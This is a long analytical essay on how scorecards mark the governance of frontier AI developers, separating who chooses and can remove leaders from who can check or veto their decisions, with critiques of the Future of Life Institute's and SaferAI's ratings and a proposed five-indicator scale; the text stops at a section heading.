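# Scoring the governance of AI developers: who decides, and what checks them

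## The two questions, and where the line between them falls

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Researchers and non-profit groups publish scorecards that mark several of these companies on stated criteria. Most scorecards include governance, which covers who makes a company's decisions, under what rules, and who can object. A company usually gets a single mark for all of this.

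A developer's governance mark combines the answers to two questions. The first is who chose the people in charge and whether they answer for what they do. The second is whether anyone else can stop them if they decide badly. A company can do well on one question and badly on the other, and the remedies have little in common. Marking the two separately requires a rule for what counts under each, because some of the most important bodies, above all the board of directors, are involved in both.

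### The people and bodies involved

The chief executive normally gives the order to release a new model, but sometimes a founder makes the real decision. Some technology companies issue a class of shares with extra votes, and a founder who holds enough of them can outvote everyone else while owning a minority of the company. A company's internal decision-makers are the executives, founders and controlling owners who can order a training run, a release or a pause.

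The board of directors sits above the chief executive. It sets strategy, is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive, according to Schuett (2023) in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most mental tasks.) Schuett adds that many directors work part-time and rely on the executives for information. In a few companies, a trust or foundation, which is a separate legal body with a stated purpose, appoints some or all of the directors.

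AI developers often have an internal safety group, below the chief executive, that reviews models and advises on whether to release them. The group usually works under a safety framework, the company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Auditors compare what a company does with a standard. Some are employees who report to the board, and others come from outside firms. An auditor is independent if the company cannot influence their work through appointment, pay or dismissal. A regulator is a public body with legal powers, which may include demanding documents, imposing fines or halting an activity.

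Scorecards turn all this into numbers using indicators. An indicator is one item that someone gathers evidence on and marks. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by statisticians at the OECD and the European Commission, defines it as a measure derived from a series of observed facts. A composite index weights many indicators and combines them into a single number. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, does this on a small scale in the audit entry of its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The entry gives equal weight to two indicators, one on an internal audit function and one on the use of external auditors. One company got 0 per cent for internal audit and 75 for external auditors, which gave it an audit mark of 38.

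### Two companies with the same mark

Harrow and Linden are invented AI developers. Harrow's directors chose their chief executive after an open search, in which they asked every candidate about a time when safety had cost them money. The directors review her work each year, can dismiss her by a simple majority, and hold back part of her pay for five years in case a decision turns out badly. But under Harrow's rules, she alone decides on each release. No auditor sees the models, and no regulator has authority over them.

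Linden's founder made himself chief executive. He holds 60 per cent of the votes, so nobody can remove him, and he has a history of dismissing warnings. Linden happens to operate in a country where a public supervisor must approve every release. The supervisor's staff read the same files as Linden's engineers, and the supervisor can fine the company or order it to withdraw a model.

Suppose Harrow scores 90 out of 100 for how it chooses its leader and holds her to account, and 20 for what can stop her. Linden scores 20 and 90 on the same two questions. With equal weights, both companies score 55 overall.

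Suppose both chief executives mistakenly approve a release despite a serious warning. Harrow's chief executive releases the model on Friday, and the directors meet on Monday. They can dismiss her, but if she has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), they cannot get them back. Harrow therefore depends on its chief executive rarely making a bad decision. At Linden, the supervisor refuses to sign and the release stops. But the founder keeps his position and will try again, so Linden depends on the supervisor catching every bad decision he makes.

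A reader who wants to improve the companies' governance needs to know which company has which problem. Harrow needs somebody with a veto, and Linden needs a way to replace its founder. The OECD handbook lists as one drawback of composite indices that they may disguise serious failings in some dimensions and make the proper remedy harder to find when their makers do not show how they built them. An index can hide a failing through compensation, in which a high mark on one dimension makes up for a low mark on another.

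### Selection, accountability and external checks

Selection covers who appoints the decision-makers, by what votes and on what criteria. Accountability is whether decision-makers must answer for what they did and can be removed or penalized for it. An external check is a body outside the group of decision-makers that can inspect or block a decision, or punish those who made it.

Selection and accountability belong under the same question because the power to appoint and the power to remove are hard to assess separately. A board that can hire a chief executive but never dismiss her loses its power over her once she is hired. Political scientists who study heads of government also group the two powers together. Teorell and Lindberg (2019), in *Beyond Democracy-Dictatorship Measures*, describe leaders in 192 countries since 1789 by what their power rests on, such as inheritance, the army or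 a vote of parliament. As a general principle, they give the rules of appointment and dismissal equal standing. They also distinguish a parliament that may dismiss a leader whenever it wishes from one that may only impeach, since impeachment requires a serious offence first. The same distinction applies to companies, where directors who can remove a chief executive at will have more power over her than directors who must first prove misconduct.

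The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever hears the account. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates holding someone to account from merely receiving information. Publishing documents is therefore not enough, since a company could put a thousand pages about its decisions online without its chief executive having to appear before anyone.

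Bovens also counts a veto, meaning a forum's power to block or amend an actor's decisions, as a possible consequence and therefore as part of accountability. This complicates scoring, because the board's veto and its power to dismiss would fall into the same category. He concedes that the line is thin, but he preserves some distinction by treating accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, laws and financial incentives also direct conduct, but they don't require anyone to explain himself.

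*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines accountability more broadly still, as constraints on a government's use of political power. Under that definition, most of what can stop a chief executive counts as accountability, which leaves little to score separately. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates the two. It rates arrangements for governing AI, such as laws and self-regulation, on six dimensions. One is accountability in Bovens's sense, and another is whether external mechanisms have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system. This is a precedent for giving two scores, although the accountability dimension includes "demonstrated enforcement", which a strict scorer might move to the other dimension.

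These disputes are about the meaning of a word, and a scorecard can settle them by choosing one definition and keeping to it. Deciding where to draw the line between the decision-makers and their checks is harder, because moving it changes the scores.

### Two places to draw the line

A check has to be external to whatever it checks. The boundary can go around the executives and any founder or owner who can give them orders. Non-executive directors are then outside it, so a board with a veto is an external check. If the boundary instead goes around the company, the whole board, the safety group and the internal auditors are inside it, and the remaining checks are regulators, courts and outside firms.

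The case for the executive boundary is that a few people can give a bad order, and anyone who can countermand it acts as a check, even from inside the company. People inside a company also have different interests. Schuett gives the example of a head of research whose career would gain from a release and who therefore plays down the risks to the board. The directors are legally answerable for risks they learn about mostly from people with a reason to slant what they report. Treating directors and the people who report to them as a single group, "the company", hides a conflict that good governance is supposed to manage.

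Using the company boundary also has a practical drawback. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that, as far as they can see, no leading AI company has yet described who outside it can stop anything. If they are right, a scorecard that uses this boundary will give nearly every company the same very low mark for blocking power. That might be a fair verdict on the industry, but it wouldn't help distinguish one company from another.

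There is also a good argument for drawing the line at the company boundary. Directors and executives serve the same shareholders, watch the same competitors, and succeed or fail together. A board may well restrain a reckless chief executive and still approve a risk that every rival is taking, because falling behind would hurt the company, while much of the harm from the risk would fall on other people. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the organisation building a system cannot be the only one to decide whether it is safe enough. They add that investors' valuations already assume fast development, and directors answer to investors.

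A company's legal boundary is also easier to see because anyone can look it up, whereas finding out who really gives the orders inside the company may take a lawsuit or a leak. Bovens describes the same difficulty in government, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Courts and auditors often respond by holding the whole organisation to account.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the company boundary to divide the questions they want AI developers to answer in public. They ask who inside the organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes, and who outside it checks the decision and what those people can do when they disagree. This division works well for questioning a company, but using it to score one brings back the original problem, because the question about insiders covers both whether anyone can veto a decision and whether anyone can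 lose their job over it. A high mark on that question might describe Harrow or a company whose directors can block any release but have never reviewed the chief executive's work.

### A rule that sorts powers

Both boundaries misplace some of the board's powers because they sort whole bodies rather than individual powers. A scorer who treats the board as external will be tempted to count all its powers as checks, including its power to hire the chief executive. If she treats it as internal, she will count its veto over a release towards the leadership score instead of as a check.

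The solution is to sort each power by what it acts on. The power to appoint or remove leaders counts as selection and accountability, while the power to inspect, veto or punish a decision counts as a check. A scorer therefore marks a board twice, once for its power to appoint and remove the chief executive and once for its power to check her decisions.

The two marks rest on different evidence, so this is not double counting. Voting rights and the company's charter show who can remove the chief executive, while the safety framework and the written powers of the board's committees show who holds the veto. The two powers are also separate in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies and gave nine of them 10 per cent or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board. It found that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial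 discretion over whether to go ahead. Most of the nine companies' boards can presumably dismiss a chief executive, as boards ordinarily can, yet the frameworks give them next to no part in the decision.

Penalties are classified by whether they fall on a company or a person. A fine on the company for an unsafe release, or an order to withdraw the model, penalizes the decision and counts as a check. If a court bars a chief executive from running companies, or a board cancels her bonus, she bears the loss personally, so the penalty counts as accountability. An order to withdraw a model comes after the release but still acts on the decision, so checks can't be distinguished from accountability just by whether they come before or after the event.

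The rule is less clear-cut for threats. Harrow's directors have no veto, but they could call the chief executive on Thursday and threaten to dismiss her if the model ships. Bovens notes that people often adjust their behaviour because they anticipate a bad judgement, so a power of dismissal can restrain decisions that nobody formally blocks. The rule still puts that power on the accountability side. The threat works only if the directors hear of the release in time and the chief executive cares more about keeping her job than about shipping. A veto also requires the directors to hear in time, but it doesn't depend on what the chief executive wants.

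A scorer can still note whether each check is inside or outside the company, so a reader who distrusts boards can count only the outside ones.

### Who appoints, pays, dismisses and overrides

After deciding which side a power belongs on, a scorer still has to judge how much weight to give it. A safety reviewer whom the chief executive can dismiss at will is a check, but a weak one. The scorer can assess a power's weight by asking who appoints the body that holds it, who pays that body, who can dismiss it, and who can override it.

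Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise these points most. They test a supervisor by asking who can fire it and "who pays the pension". They take the reasoning from banking, where a bank that paid its own supervisor could stop paying after a disagreement. They also cite NASA, which has a separate team check any software whose failure could kill an astronaut. That team has its own technical judgement, managers and budget, on the view that one kind of independence is not enough. The question about overriding covers a different weakness. Even if a reviewer's job is secure, the chief executive may be able to read her report and go ahead anyway.

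The table applies the rule and the four questions to six items that scorers might place on either side of the line. The answers describe common arrangements, but companies depart from them, so a scorer would need each company's documents.

| Item | Where the rule puts it | Who appoints it? | Who pays it? | Who can dismiss it? | Who can override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Both sides: selection and accountability for hiring and removing the chief executive, check for a veto over decisions | Shareholders, a controlling founder or a trust | The company | Whoever holds the deciding votes | No executive; a controlling founder can replace the directors |
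| Appointing trust | Selection and accountability, at one remove; also a check if its rules let it block a decision | The founders at first, later often the trustees themselves | The company or an endowment | The other trustees, or whoever can change its rules | Shareholders, if they can change its rules |
| Safety advisory group | Check, by inspection | The chief executive | The company | The chief executive | The chief executive, unless the group has a veto |
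| Internal audit | Check, by inspection | The board, or executives with its approval | The company, from a budget the board approves | The board | The board, by taking no action |
| Whistleblowing channel | Check, by passing on information; also accountability if complaints about leaders reach a body that can remove them | The company, the board or the state sets it up | Whoever set it up | Whoever set it up | Whoever receives the report and ignores it |
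| Paid outside tester | Check, by inspection | The company | The company | The company, by ending the contract | The chief executive, by releasing anyway |

The four questions tend to favor internal audit over a paid outside tester, whereas a line drawn at the company boundary would credit the tester for being external. The company chooses the tester, pays for the work and decides whether to renew the contract, and the person who ordered the test can ignore the result. Internal auditors, in Schuett's strict sense, form a team that reports directly to the board and that senior management cannot interfere with. He also expects them to see more than outsiders do, because companies are reluctant to hand over sensitive research. Still, an internal auditor's findings may go no further than the directors, who cannot act on them if they have no say over releases.

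There is no settled way to divide the work among such bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves the roles of internal audit, outside evaluation, safety teams and the board to future research. The table sorts these bodies for scoring and is not a guide to how many of them a company needs.

The answers to the two questions can change for a safety advisory group even if it stays inside the company. Usually the chief executive makes nearly every decision and the group only advises. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests making such groups, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, "independent within the lab". Its model is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose leaders serve staggered fourteen-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and do not depend on Congress for money. A safety group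 with similar protections would deserve a much higher score as a check.

Whistleblowing channels carry information but have no power of their own, so their score depends on who receives the reports and what happens to the people who make them. A channel that leads back to the manager the complaint is about hardly counts as a check. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord that stops the whole factory and nobody may punish the worker for it.

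The answers can also differ between one body's powers. Meta's Oversight Board rules on which posts Facebook and Instagram may take down. One of its founding members writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not. The member maintains that the money has not compromised the board's independence, which may be right, but the member is an interested party. A scorer would enter the case rulings as a veto and the recommendations as advice, with the same note about funding beside each.

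The hardest entry is a board that includes decision-makers. Suppose three of seven directors are executives. The other four can stop a release only if they all vote against it, so a scorer should look at what those four can do alone. At Linden, even four votes are a weak check, because a founder with 60 per cent of the shareholder votes can normally replace the directors who opposed him. His voting control therefore lowers the board's mark on both dimensions, since the board cannot remove him and its veto lasts only as long as he tolerates it. Both low marks are correct, but they come from a single fact. The scorer should note this beside the marks, so that readers don't mistake them for two separate failings.

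## What the existing scorecards count

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, both publish scorecards with a separate mark for governance. Neither scorecard covers who can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, a basic fact about selection and accountability. Both cover external checks, but the institute spreads them over four grades, and SaferAI combines them with workplace culture and public reporting in one score. SaferAI publishes enough detail for readers to regroup its items, and doing so changes the companies' ranking.

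### How the Future of Life Institute grades governance

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades by domain, though not every expert graded every domain.

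The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains, so governance makes up a sixth of the overall score. Experts have no fixed weights to follow within a domain, so one can base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure while another treats structure as one of four items.

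Anthropic came first overall with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI came second with 2.28, which is a C in the index's table of grades but a C+ in its text. The C is probably right, because the institute evidently rounds down. It gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3) even though 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7), and 2.28 rounds down to a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives OpenAI a C.

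The governance domain has four indicators. The first, on company structure and mandate, covers whether a company's legal form, ownership and duties allow it to put safety ahead of short-term profit. The other three are about whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and what has happened to employees who raised concerns.

The grading sheet for this domain has no item on who can appoint or remove the chief executive. Only the entry for Anthropic describes similar powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, can select and remove a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement. This is useful indirect evidence about who selects the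 chief executive, but the entry doesn't cover the directors' power over the chief executive.

The other entries are less informative. OpenAI's is long and records that a non-profit foundation "remains in control" of the company, but it omits what that control consists of and who picks the foundation's directors. Six entries contain only the phrase "For-profit company", plus a note in one that Google DeepMind is part of Google. An expert reading Meta's entry would not learn who holds the votes or whether anyone could outvote its founder.

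The table shows the governance grades next to the sheet's information about structure. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Governance grade, Winter 2025 | Governance grade, Summer 2026 | Structure, as the 2026 sheet records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | Public benefit corporation; a trust selects some directors |
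| OpenAI | C+ | C | Public benefit corporation; a non-profit foundation controls it |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | For-profit company, part of Google |
| Meta | D | D+ | For-profit company |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- | For-profit company |
| Z.ai | D | F | For-profit company |
| xAI | D | F | Gave up benefit-corporation status in 2024; SpaceX bought it in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | For-profit company |
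| Mistral | Not graded | F | For-profit company |

(A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders.)

Anthropic's grade rose between the two editions and OpenAI's fell, but the sheet marks both companies' structures as unchanged. The changes in grade must therefore come from the whistleblowing evidence or from experts weighing the same facts differently. Outsiders can't tell which, because one new expert joined the panel in between and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. OpenAI's lower grade therefore doesn't show that its leaders had become harder to remove.

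### Whistleblowing as three-quarters of governance

Under the sorting rule, a whistleblowing channel counts mainly as a check, and it supports accountability only through complaints about leaders. The institute examines these channels in unusual detail, scoring each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items drawn mostly from international standards. The items include whether employees can report anonymously and whether the company must acknowledge a report within seven days.

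Only one of the 29 items deals directly with complaints about senior executives or directors. It covers whether a company has a separate channel for such complaints, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. OpenAI and Google score 10 on it, and the other seven companies score 0, including Anthropic, which has the best governance grade. The institute gives 0 whenever it finds no information, so Anthropic may have such a channel without describing it. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised a route to the directors for complaints about one executive, the officer in charge of the framework.

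The top three average scores for policy quality are close, at 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI, but the companies' governance grades are B, C- and C. Most of the gap presumably comes from the other three indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies while Google DeepMind does not, and the experts also criticised several companies for treating whistleblowers worse than they commit to in their policies. Company structure could also account for much of the gap, but its share can't be calculated without fixed weights.

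The institute's definition of an A adds to the difficulty because it combines clear and enforceable accountability at all levels with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems. An expert who finds excellent oversight but a chief executive who cannot be removed must give one grade for both.

### Checks that sit outside the governance grade

The index counts much of what can stop a bad decision under other domains. The risk assessment domain includes outside review of a company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws in a system. The safety frameworks domain includes an indicator called risk governance, which covers who owns each risk and whether there is independent oversight. The information sharing domain includes a company's record of reporting serious incidents to governments. Including the three whistleblowing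 indicators, eight indicators in four domains bear on external checks. One more, company structure, bears on selection and accountability. The remaining 28 cover other matters, such as how models perform on safety tests and how much research a company publishes.

This arrangement puts some of the most serious findings about governance in a different grade, where a reader who looked only at the governance column would miss them. In the discussion of safety frameworks, the experts object that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. They find no clear decision-making authority at Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute adds that it is unclear which internal body there could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The experts also note that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment.

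The institute collects some of the evidence needed to score external checks. Its 2026 survey asks companies whether each outside evaluator has financial or governance ties to them, or depends on them commercially to a material degree. These questions resemble the tests of who appoints and who pays. The index reports that some outside testing, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is less independent because the developer pays for it. But this finding affects the risk assessment grade, where both companies earned a C+, the highest grade in that domain.

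There is a reasonable case for organising an index this way. Its domains follow the work of developing a model, so an engineer who wants to improve testing can find everything about testing in one place. The index also tracks companies over time, and moving indicators between domains would disrupt that comparison. Readers could still regroup the indicators themselves if the institute published a score for each one. For most indicators, it publishes only the evidence and a grade for the whole domain, so readers can't combine the eight indicators that concern checks into a separate score.

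### Legal form and real power

An older scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, had the same gap. It rated companies on how well they were guarding against large-scale risks from AI, and its criteria in 2024 included internal governance. A critic writing as Dan H objected that the governance criteria rewarded a company's legal form but left out whether its chief executive can be fired and who picked its board.

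His objection applies equally to the Future of Life Institute's structure indicator, whose examples of binding mechanisms are public benefit status, capped returns for investors and "empowered governance bodies". Only the last is about who holds power over whom. Public benefit status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't determine who chooses the directors or whether they will want to do so.

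xAI's history shows that a company's legal form can have little to do with who holds power over it. According to the index, xAI registered as an ordinary for-profit company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation the next month and quietly dropped that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation. A scorer going by legal form would have changed xAI's mark twice, but nothing in the record suggests that either change in form affected anyone's ability to remove its chief executive.

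Legal form is still useful evidence. Company charters are dated legal documents, which makes companies easy to compare, and courts and officials can hold directors to a stated purpose. The threat of legal action seems to have mattered at OpenAI. In late 2024 it proposed to release its business from the non-profit's control, and critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 the non-profit's chairman announced that the non-profit would keep control. Legal form is therefore worth recording, but the scorer needs a separate entry for the powers to appoint and remove, because form is not a substitute for them.

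### What SaferAI scores

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores a narrower body of evidence in finer detail. It covers only the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent for each. A firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

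The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and risk governance. Overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. For risk governance alone, scores range from 7 to 49, with a median of 20. SaferAI also calculates the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 75 per cent for governance, the highest of the four dimensions. The researchers suggest that good governance practices already exist, many of them long established in banking and aviation, and that most AI companies haven't adopted them.

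Risk governance has six parts. The table gives their weights and the best mark any company earned in each.

| Part | Weight | What earns marks | Best mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | Named owners for each risk; a management risk committee; rules for go-ahead decisions; plans for incidents | G42, 54% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | A risk officer; an advisory committee; risk tracking; people who can challenge executives; reports to the board; a central risk team | OpenAI, 48% |
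| Audit | 20% | Internal audit; external audit | G42, 58% |
| Oversight | 20% | A board committee on risk; another governing body outside the board | Anthropic, 50% |
| Culture | 10% | Leaders' stated commitment; risk awareness among staff; protection for people who speak up | Anthropic, 63% |
| Transparency | 5% | Public reports on risks and on governance; information shared with governments and other companies | Anthropic and G42, 72% |

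The marks for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, should be read with caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the study discloses. The study also notes that companies away from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, since they face less pressure to carry them out.

None of the six parts covers how a chief executive is appointed or could be removed. This is partly due to the evidence SaferAI chose, since companies normally put rules on hiring and dismissal in their charter and bylaws, not in their safety framework. For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent on the criterion for governing bodies outside the board because it consults its trust on policy changes and sends it reports on capabilities and safeguards. The reasoning for that mark did not consider the trust's power to choose directors, which is probably more important.

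SaferAI also scores whether a framework describes a practice, not how well the practice works. OpenAI gets 90 per cent for having an advisory committee, even though its framework lets the leadership make decisions without the committee. The study notes that a company could earn full marks for external audit while hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. A high mark for a check therefore shows that it exists on paper, but not who appoints it, pays for it, or can dismiss or override it.

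SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The study's figures are older, and for Anthropic they describe a framework the company replaced in February 2026. They still show how the sorting works.

### Sorting SaferAI's criteria again

The study publishes a mark for every criterion, so a reader can split the governance score in two. Four of the 20 risk governance criteria concern who makes a decision and would have to answer for it: named risk owners, the management risk committee, the rules for go-ahead decisions and the executive risk officer. The committee and the officer belong in this group because the committee's members and the officer are executives, so they aren't external to the decision-makers. These four criteria carry 22 per cent of the governance weight.

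Nine criteria, with 55 per cent of the weight, are about checks. Six cover checks inside the company: the advisory committee, people who can challenge executives, risk reports to the board, internal audit, the board's risk committee and protection for staff who speak up. Three extend outside it: external audit, governing bodies other than the board, and information shared with governments and other companies. The remaining seven criteria, such as tracking risks and publishing reports, are left out because they give nobody power over a leader or a decision.

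Each new score is the average of its criteria, weighted as SaferAI weights them. External audit, for example, is half of a part worth 20 per cent, so its weight is 10. Other governing bodies also have a weight of 10, and shared information has a weight of 1.67. Anthropic's marks on these three criteria are 75, 75 and 90, so its score for checks outside the company is (10 × 75 + 10 × 75 + 1.67 × 90) ÷ 21.67, or 76.

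The table compares two boundaries for the three companies with the highest governance scores. All nine checks count when the boundary is drawn around the executives, but only the three from outside the company count when it is drawn around the company. The accountability score is the same in both cases because it is about people rather than who checks them.

| Company | SaferAI's governance score | Accountability | Checks, executive boundary | Checks, company boundary |
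|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 (1st) | 47 (2nd) | 51 (1st) | 76 (1st) |
| G42 | 38 (2nd) | 50 (1st) | 35 (3rd) | 48 (2nd) |
| OpenAI | 35 (3rd) | 24 (3rd) | 40 (2nd) | 24 (3rd) |

OpenAI moves the most when insiders are excluded. With insiders counted, it beats G42 on checks because its framework allows the board to reverse executives' decisions and because it has a standing advisory committee, also inside the company. When only outsiders count, OpenAI is left with some third-party testing of its safeguards and security, and G42 passes it because it promises annual external audits. The ranking of these two companies therefore depends on whether the reader trusts boards, even though the marks are the same.

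G42's lead on accountability comes almost entirely from one criterion. G42 earned 90 per cent for having a management risk committee of four senior staff, including its general counsel, and the other two companies earned nothing. A scorer might argue that the committee is a check, because these four aren't the people who order releases. Counting the committee as a check would put Anthropic first on accountability. It would also put G42 above OpenAI on checks, by 41 to 36, even with the boundary around the executives.

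Anthropic's trust is also hard to classify as inside or outside the company. It is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, which is a good reason to count it as outside. But Anthropic has a say in choosing new trustees, and its stockholders can change the trust's powers. If the trust counts as part of the company, Anthropic loses first place for outside checks, and the scores become 90 for G42, 77 for Anthropic and 44 for OpenAI.

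A scorer could also draw the boundary around the company and move the six inside checks into the first score, because they show how the company governs itself. OpenAI's score would then rise from half of Anthropic's to the same level, at 40 each. OpenAI's leaders would be no easier to remove, and the score would rise mainly because it treated the board's power over decisions as power over the people who make them.

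Re-sorting can't fix a deeper weakness in the accountability column, which is that its four criteria reward a company for writing down who decides but don't require that person to face consequences. Linden, the invented company whose founder can't be removed, could earn full marks for risk ownership by naming the founder as the owner of every risk. There are no selection criteria to re-sort, so scoring selection properly requires new evidence.

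### Five companies in two different orders

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both scorecards. Both put Anthropic first for governance and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. The Future of Life Institute gives Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, while SaferAI gives xAI 16 per cent, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12.

SaferAI's scores differ little here, and a single criterion could reverse their order, but the reasons for the differences show that the two scorecards count different facts as "governance". Google DeepMind told the institute a good deal about its whistleblowing policy in the survey, and the institute scores policy quality as a separate indicator. SaferAI reads only the framework, where Google DeepMind refers vaguely to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". xAI gains in SaferAI's scoring from written promises,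 including one to protect whistleblowers, while the institute found no public whistleblowing policy and gave xAI an average of 1.0 out of 10 for policy quality.

The two scorecards are also not fully independent. The institute takes its safety framework indicators and the underlying evidence from SaferAI, although its own experts do the grading. If both scorecards fault a company's risk governance, the two findings are partly based on the same evidence.

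Even together, the two scorecards would miss checks at both Harrow and Linden. SaferAI has no criterion for the power of Harrow's directors to dismiss the chief executive or hold back her pay, and the institute's sheet would probably list Harrow only as a for-profit company. SaferAI would give Linden credit only for what Linden promised in its own framework, so a public supervisor imposed by law might not raise its score.

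The institute comes closer on this point, because it gives its experts background on the law. Its summary of Chinese regulation describes security assessments before deployment, fines of up to 5 per cent of turnover and the power to suspend a service. No indicator scores these powers, but the institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Some experts evidently gave credit for it, so how much credit Linden received for its supervisor would depend on which experts graded it.

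## Scoring how leaders are chosen and held to account

Most of the evidence that both scorecards leave out is in company charters, stock exchange filings and agreements with public officials. A scorer can work through it in five steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. Name the person who can order a training run, a release or a pause. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the president, Greg Brockman, as running the company day to day, so a scorer should trace both men. If a company names nobody, the scorer can assume that the chief executive decides.
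2. Trace who appoints that person, then who appoints the appointers. The chain ends at a person nobody appoints, such as a founder with most of the votes, or at a body that fills its own vacancies.
3. Find out who can remove the decision-maker, by what vote and on what grounds. Then check who could change that rule, since a power of removal is worth little if the leader's allies can abolish it first.
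4. Look for an occasion when somebody used the power, or tried to, and see what happened over the following weeks.
5. List what the leader's judges stand to gain from the company's growth, and what the leader would personally lose by breaking a commitment.

### Five indicators

The first step identifies whom to score, and the other four steps supply five indicators. The table gives a scale for each indicator. "Judges" are the people who can remove the leader, or who appoint those who can.

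| Mark | Appointment | Removal on paper | Removal in use | Conflicts of interest | Personal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The leader can replace whoever makes the appointment | The leader's own votes can block it | People entitled to hold the leader to account tried and got nowhere | The company doesn't disclose the judges' interests | No published rule would cost the leader anything |
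| 1 | Others appoint, but most owe their posts to the leader | It takes a supermajority or proof of misconduct | The judges removed the leader, who soon returned | The company discloses them, and nearly all the judges have a stake in the business or work for it | The leader can lose pay, but only over other matters, such as false accounts |
| 2 | The leader cannot replace the majority that appoints | A simple majority can do it at will, but the leader's allies may be able to change the rule | The judges overruled or penalized the leader, and the decision held | Some members of the top appointing body have no stake in the business or no seat on its board | A published policy lets the board penalize a broken safety commitment |
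| 3 | As 2, with published criteria for the job | As 2, but the leader's allies cannot change the rule | The judges removed a leader, and the removal held | No member of that body has a stake | The policy fixes the penalty in advance |
| 4 | As 3, with a record of how the candidates compared | As 3, and every document that could alter the rule is public | As 3, with published reasons | As 3, and most directors have no stake either | As 3, and the board has applied it |
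| Evidence | Charter, share classes, search records | Charter, bylaws, voting agreements | Minutes, court records, outside reviews | Filings, lists of directors' posts and holdings | Pay reports, employment contracts |

Press reports are enough evidence for the lower marks. A 3 or 4 should require the governing document or the company's own published terms, except on removal in use. Harrow, the invented company that holds back part of its chief executive's pay for five years, would get a 3 for penalties if it published the arrangement.

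A company that publishes nothing gets 0 in the four columns that depend on documents. Companies decide what to publish, so giving them the benefit of the doubt would reward secrecy. If a company has no history of dismissals, the scorer writes "untested" in the "removal in use" column instead of a number, because its leader may never have given cause for dismissal.

### OpenAI: a dismissal that lasted less than a week

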